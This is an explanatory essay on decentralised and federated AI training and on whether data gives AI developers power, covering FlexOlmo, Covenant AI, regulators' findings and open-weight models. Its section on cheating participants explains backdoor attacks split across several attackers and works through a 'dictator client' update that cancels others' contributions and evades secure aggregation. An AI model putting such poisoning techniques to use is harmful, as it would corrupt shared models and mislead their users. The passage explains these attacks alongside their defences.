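An update is hard to withdraw once a server has averaged it with others. *FlexOlmo* (2025), a design from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, keeps contributions separate instead.

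FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model made of several modules with a routing step that selects which to use for a given piece of text. One module learns from public data. Each data owner trains another on its own records and hands over the module instead of the records. The owners don't have to train together or at the same time. Whoever runs the model can later include or exclude a module without retraining. The researchers built models with up to 37 billion parameters and tested them on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' modules improved results by an average of 41 per cent over the public module alone.

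Suppose a medical publisher, a law firm and a newspaper each contribute a module to a model. If the newspaper objects to a new use, it can ask for its module to be left out, while the other two stay in. It does not need to persuade the others, as it would if all three had to vote on a new use. Without that module, the model would lose its skill with news, whereas one phone owner's refusal has no measurable effect on Google.

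The veto works only if whoever runs the model respects it. Someone with a copy of the newspaper's module can go on using it, so the newspaper needs a contract or has to run the module on its own machines. A module can also memorise its training text, so handing it over may expose records the owner never shared. The method suits owners with enough data and computing to train a useful module, which excludes a single phone. Still, it gives publishers, hospitals and companies a form of control that federated averaging does not, and they can use it even if no one has worked out how to remove the coordinator.

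### Participants who cheat

An open network has to deal with people who join in bad faith. Macrocosmos opened an early version of its system to anyone in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. A year later, the company tried Orion-100B only on machines it had rented itself.

The simplest fraud is to collect payment without working, for instance by copying another participant's update. Covenant AI's validator assigned each participant a particular portion of the text and gave a negative score if their update did not improve the model's predictions on that portion more than on random text. Fake identities are harder to rule out. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 participants over the run and call this a lower bound because an identity can pass to a new owner, but the true number could also be lower because one owner could hold several identities.

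Other participants may want to change the model. In a backdoor attack, someone trains the model to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain phrase. Alipour and Amiri note in *Power to the Clients* (2025) that several attackers can each supply part of the backdoor, so that every update looks harmless.

Alipour and Amiri describe a "dictator client", which erases everybody else's contributions. Suppose three hospitals train a model that is a single number, starting at 0, and the server adds up the changes they send. Hospital A sends 1, B sends 3 and C sends 5, so the model becomes 9. Hospital A subtracts its own 1 and finds that the others added 8. In the next round it works out the change it would have made if it had been training alone, say 1 again, and sends 1 − 8 = −7. B and C send 2 and 4, so the model becomes 9 − 7 + 2 + 4 = 8. This is A's own total of 2 plus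 the 6 that B and C have just added, which A will remove in the following round.

At the end, only the others' contributions from the last round survive, and these hardly affect a model that has trained for many rounds. The attacker needs no information about anyone else's data. Alipour and Amiri confirmed the effect in simulations with five clients, where the server added up the updates and every client took part in every round. Consortia of institutions often have every member take part in every round too. The attacker ends up with a model it could have trained alone, so the attack makes sense mainly for a participant that wants to sabotage rivals or get them to use a model that reflects its own data.

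A server can defend itself by limiting the size of each update, because a dictator needs a large update to cancel everyone else's contributions at once. Covenant AI scaled updates against the median size for this reason. But secure aggregation makes such checks difficult because it shows the coordinator only a total. In the earlier example, three phones sent 5, 7 and 9, and the coordinator saw 21. If phone B sent 700 instead of 7, the coordinator would see 714 and could discard the round, but it could not tell which phone to exclude. If phone B sent a carefully poisoned 8, the coordinator would see 22 and would not detect the attack.

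The internet runs avoid this conflict because they train on public text, so Covenant AI's participants can publish their updates for everyone to inspect without harming anyone's privacy. A network of strangers training on private messages would have to both hide the updates and check them. A TEE can do both, and Google's new system already limits each upload's influence inside one. But someone has to run the secure machine and write its program, which is most of a coordinator's job.

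### Who answers for the model

A coordinator can refuse a harmful task, halt a run that goes wrong and be taken to court. Teutonic-I shows what can happen when those responsibilities are divided among many participants. Its published description documents no safety training and does not name the 12 datasets, give their licences or explain how anyone filtered them. It also does not report whether anyone checked the training data for questions from the tests on which the model did so well. The description advises people who deploy the model to add their own moderation and human oversight.

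Governments would also find such projects harder to regulate. As Epoch AI points out, many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on training happening in a few large data centres that officials can find. Such rules would cover less if training took place over the internet. Given the gap in computing, this is more a problem for the future than for today's most capable models.

Supporters can fairly reply that all of these projects have people who can be held responsible. Lidin and colleagues put their names to Covenant-72B, and Steeves and three others to Teutonic-I. Given the European rulings on Facebook pages and the Jehovah's Witnesses, a network's founders could not count on escaping liability for personal data by arguing that its participants are responsible. Anyone can also download and alter an open model trained by a single company, which cannot recall it either. Supporters who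 make this argument are convincing about liability, but they concede that somebody is still in charge.

Institutions can more easily assign responsibility for a model trained without a central coordinator, because they need not be anonymous. Hospitals that take turns combining updates can sign a contract that makes one of them responsible for the model, and replace that hospital when the contract ends.

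### How much control has moved

Very little has changed for people with phones. Plexus has run only in simulations. A real version would depend on Apple and Google, as the contact-tracing apps did, and someone would still have to choose what it trained.

Institutions have gained more, mainly because they hold records and can refuse to share them. Splitting or rotating the server's role reduces their need to trust an outsider, and FlexOlmo-style modules could let them leave without ruining the project. Neither method settles disagreements about what to train.

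Small teams such as Covenant AI's now use borrowed machines to train large language models that only a well-funded company could have trained in 2023. They have about a thousandth of the large companies' computing power, but they decide almost as much about their models as those companies do about theirs. They have less power over the people who work with them, because the code and the models are public. Covenant AI's participants could carry on without anyone's permission after its founder walked out.

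## Whether data is what gives AI developers their power

Covenant AI owned no private data and trained a model with 72 billion parameters on text that anyone could collect. It stayed far behind the leading companies because it had about a thousandth of their computing power. This casts doubt on the hope that leaving data on people's phones will spread power over AI, because that hope assumes that the leading developers owe their position to the data they hold. Veale also doubts that hope, because a company can run programs on people's devices instead of holding their data. Competition authorities instead ask what a developer needs and which of those things its rivals can't get.

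### What a leading developer needs

A company that wants to build one of the best models needs computing power (specialised chips and data centres to house them), money to pay for it, engineers who know how to train very large models, and data. It also needs distribution, a way to put the model in front of people, such as a phone, a search engine or an office program. All five are necessary, but an input gives a company power over others only if they can't easily get it too.

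The best evidence from inside the companies comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply documents and answer questions about their partnerships. Its staff described the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). One company had written internally that progress at the frontier was "primarily about money and compute", though it also depended strongly on talent. A cloud company had written that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

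By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Smaller developers struggled to get chips at any price. One cloud company admitted internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, and some customers waited months.

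The FTC's choice of subject probably exaggerates how much computing matters compared with data. The FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and developers, and the main purpose of those partnerships was to exchange money for computing, so the documents are largely about chips. A study of deals with publishers would have found more about data. The evidence also stops in September 2024.

Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still call computing "the most significant bottleneck". Their think tank, cep, adds that an electricity shortage is worsening this bottleneck, while competition among models is currently working.

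The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found the same contrast in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The number of developers offering language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually kept such a position for only a few months. The supply of chips and cloud services is much more concentrated. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expect $660 billion in 2026.

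Several newcomers have reached the frontier, which should have been very hard if exclusive data were the main source of power. This is only suggestive evidence against that view, since the newcomers may have had good data as well as plenty of money.

### How much data counts for

None of these authorities thinks data is unimportant. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) that development "still hinges on" computing, data and expertise, and that large technology companies typically have better access to all three. It also worried that the same few firms controlled the apps and platforms through which people would use the models, and it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking these firms.

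The FTC's staff found that popular products give their owners training data that outsiders can't collect, such as private messages or pages protected against copying. At least one AI developer sought training data from its cloud partner's products, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which it did not have to license.

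Developers can buy a lot of data, however. Google made a deal with the discussion site Reddit, and OpenAI made one with the publisher Axel Springer. Apple reportedly explored agreements with news organisations worth at least $50 million, about a twentieth of what Amodei said a single model cost to train. Developers can also generate artificial text with an existing model. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all done this by April 2024, although the CMA thought it unclear how far such text could replace human-written text.

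Federated learning therefore changes how a company obtains data, which is one of the five inputs and not the scarcest. A rival that was short of chips before Google stopped collecting Gboard users' typing is still short of them. Federated learning may even strengthen a company that already has the other inputs, by letting it train on data it would otherwise not have used.

### Ten million parameters against hundreds of billions

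The models that companies have trained federatedly on people's phones are also tiny compared with the models that raise concerns about the concentration of power. In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for phone-based training at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters. By September 2026, Google had used its secure hardware to train models of up to 10 million parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Compared with Google's 10 million |
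|---|---|---|
| Largest trained on Google's secure hardware by September 2026 | 10 million | 1 |
| Practical limit for phone-based training in 2024 | 10 to 20 million | 1 to 2 times |
| Stability AI's models for laptops | 3 billion | 300 times |
| FlexOlmo, with modules from separate data owners | Up to 37 billion | 3,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet on public text | 72 billion | 7,200 times |
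| Marin's model, in training since August 2026 | 535 billion | 53,500 times |

The CMA found that companies call a model small if it has fewer than about ten billion parameters, so even a "small" model can be a thousand times the size of Google's. FlexOlmo is the closest in the table to a large language model trained on separately held collections of data. It is related to federated learning but not an example of it, because nobody averages the results.

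A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than the memory of most phones. Training needs more memory still for the calculations.

Engineers can shrink what a phone has to send by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small addition to it. A large part of a language model consists of square tables of numbers. Suppose one of them, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

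$$W' = W + AB$$

where $A$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $B$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table of the same size as $W$, but $A$ and $B$ together contain only 65,536 numbers. The phone trains and sends those, 256 times fewer than before. To find out which way they should move, however, it still has to run each example through the whole model. This is why Daly and colleagues thought that models with billions of parameters would remain out of reach for phones even with LoRA.

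Hospitals and companies can avoid this limit by buying or renting suitable machines. In principle Google's newer system avoids it too, because the phone only prepares and encrypts the data. But the experiments Daly and colleagues describe used as few as 14 server machines, and much larger models may need graphics chips and faster communication between machines. Confidential training on the scale of a leading language model would again favour the companies that already own large data centres.

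### Conversations with assistants

While engineers were working out how to learn from people's typing without collecting it, people began typing a lot about their private lives into cloud services. When someone asks ChatGPT about a rash or a divorce, the message has to reach a computer that can run the model. In an ordinary service, that computer belongs to the provider or to a cloud company it hires, and the provider can read the message. Federated learning doesn't protect these messages, because it works by keeping data on the phone and people have to send them away to get an answer.

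These conversations are also more useful than typing for training an assistant. A developer first trains a language model to continue ordinary text, then trains it further on examples of requests and good replies. In one common method, people rank several replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like those ranked highest. The FTC describes this work as labour-intensive, and developers often hire contractors for it. Users supply realistic requests without payment, and sometimes rate the answers. Daly and colleagues regard users' instructions as crucial for this stage of training, but warn that these may contain sensitive information that the model could memorise.

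In late 2025 the main providers trained on consumers' conversations unless people opted out. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting was on by default. To opt out, users of Google's Gemini had to turn off the setting that saved their activity. Anthropic had previously not trained on consumers' conversations by default, but in August 2025 it asked everyone with a personal Claude account to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. People could turn it off then or later in their privacy settings. If they left it on, Anthropic would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days.

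Companies can change such settings quickly, so people who care about them need to check them from time to time. The FTC's staff warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting terms of service to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic announced its change, but the switch was on by default, so the company would get the data of people who clicked through without reading.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' conversations by default, while people with personal accounts got a setting that controlled whether theirs were used. Businesses have lawyers and can take their money elsewhere, much as the drug companies in MELLODDY could.

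Opting out of training also gives limited protection from surveillance, because the provider still receives the message and may store it, check it for misuse or hand it over to a court. A better remedy would be to run the assistant itself inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the provider could not read the conversation. Apple, Google and Meta have each built such systems for phone features. Daly and colleagues caution that the guarantees differ between systems. The systems are also vulnerable to the weaknesses of the chips they run on.

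Conversations may also be the kind of data that does most to concentrate power. A popular assistant collects more conversations, which may help its developer improve it, which attracts more users. The OECD lists such feedback loops among the risks to competition. The evidence that they already protect the leaders is weak, because a loop that strong should have kept the same few models in front for longer than a few months. But the OECD was measuring quality and price, and people may stay with an assistant for other reasons, such as its memory of past conversations or because it came with their phone. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) sees the greatest danger of lock-in in this part of the market, especially where companies build models into phone operating systems. In that case companies get the data through their control of distribution, so Apple and Google would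 have the advantage even if they had never collected anyone's typing.

### Where private data could still matter

Developers have already used much of the text on the public web, and AI models write a growing share of the new text there. Training on AI-generated text can make a model worse. Daly and colleagues therefore thought that private data might become more valuable.

Private typing could be a very large source of text for a company whose keyboard is on a billion phones, though hardly any company has one. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which the FTC's staff convert to about 11 trillion words. Google's recent Japanese keyboard model used uploads from 17.8 million phones. By a rough calculation, each of those phones would have had to supply about 630,000 words, or six novels, to match Llama 3's training text. If a billion phones contributed, about 11,000 words from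 each would be enough.

Private messages might not be very good text for training a general-purpose language model. They are ideal for teaching a keyboard to predict what people will type, but they contain few explanations of subjects such as chemistry. For keyboards, the advantage of private data seems real. Daly and colleagues cite early experiments in which large models adapted to the task without such data could not match private training on what people type. They also cite signs that good data from the right field can help models with a few billion parameters catch up with much larger ones. Models of that size can run on a laptop or a good phone, so in such cases private data could partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

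Google may be able to benefit from its users' messages without training a large model inside its secure hardware. Daly and colleagues have begun to explore using the same system to produce synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that resemble the real ones. If the examples had adequate differential privacy, Google could train a model of any size on them in an ordinary data centre, with little risk that the model would repeat users' messages. This would increase Google's advantage over developers that don't have a keyboard app.

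Specialised fields offer the best chance of spreading power. Medical records, fraud reports and laboratory results are rarely on the public web, and a developer cannot use a model to generate reliable ones. The institutions that hold them can therefore bargain with the large companies, as long as they don't hand over a copy.

How much power data holders keep depends on what they get in return for training a model. A group of hospitals could adapt a large company's model on their patients' scans and then rent the result back from the company. The scans would stay in the hospitals, but the company could raise the price or withdraw the model. The hospitals would be better off starting from a model they could keep.

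### Models that people can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, as a file that anyone can copy. These open-weight models spread power differently from federated learning, because they give users the trained model instead of leaving them in possession of their data.

A person who runs such a model on her own computer doesn't have to send her questions to anyone. If she disconnects the computer from the internet, she doesn't need to trust the developer's promises. This protects her from surveillance by the provider more completely than opting out of training does, and more simply than a TEE. But it protects only her questions. The developer may have trained the model on other people's personal data, and an employer can run the model on its own machines to analyse its staff.

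Someone who has a copy of an open-weight model can adapt it to her own purposes, and nobody can withdraw that copy, raise its price or change how it behaves. In these respects, open weights do far more than federated learning to counter the concentration of power, since a Gboard user can't take Google's model to another keyboard.

Downloadable models have become a serious alternative to closed ones. According to the CMA, Stanford researchers recorded 52 open models and 21 closed or limited ones released between September 2023 and March 2024. One of the open models, Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, reportedly rivalled OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas described a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open models as one of the most significant developments of the previous two years.

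Few people can run the largest open models at home, however. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Marin's would need 535 gigabytes of memory, whereas a typical laptop has 16 or 32. Stability AI's 3-billion-parameter models would need only about 3 gigabytes. Someone who wants complete privacy on a laptop therefore has to use a much weaker model than the best open ones. Someone who wants the best open model will usually rent a server, whose operator may be able to read the conversation. She can at least choose the operator, and a hospital or university can buy its own machines.

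Institutions can usefully combine downloadable models with federated learning. Ten hospitals could each take a copy of the same open model, train a LoRA addition on their own records, and average the additions. They would send 256 times fewer numbers for each table in the earlier example, and they would own the result. They would still need secure aggregation and noise to protect their patients, but no outside company would hold the records or control access to the model.

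Users of open models still depend on whoever trains the next one. Google, which published the open Gemma models, is also one of the largest cloud companies. A developer can stop publishing its weights at any time, and it seldom lets outsiders choose the training data or the model's purpose. The OECD says open models lower the cost of entry and put pressure on prices, but can also draw users into one company's wider set of products.

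Nobody has a good measure of open models' market share. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines revenue, the amount of text processed, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable data for the whole market are hard to get. A university that downloads a model once and uses it daily for a year adds one download and no revenue.

The importance of data also depends on what future models cost. Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) describes four outcomes, based on whether the capital needed to enter the market falls and whether models become interchangeable. If both happen, AI could become like generic medicines, which many companies can make. If neither happens, each generation of models will need more computing, proprietary data and money than the last, and only the largest companies will keep up. Data would then matter more, but mostly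 to companies that also had the computing and money.

The chip maker Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download many open models. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the US Department of Justice is asking whether the purchase could lock up an important channel for distributing AI, or tie the developers who use it to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all chip makers. Ten civil society organisations have urged European authorities to investigate, because they fear that Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on one company's hardware. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise, although Hugging Face's revenue of $150 million a year is too small to trigger the usual merger review. If Nvidia broke the promise, people could keep using the models they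 had already downloaded but would need another source for new ones.
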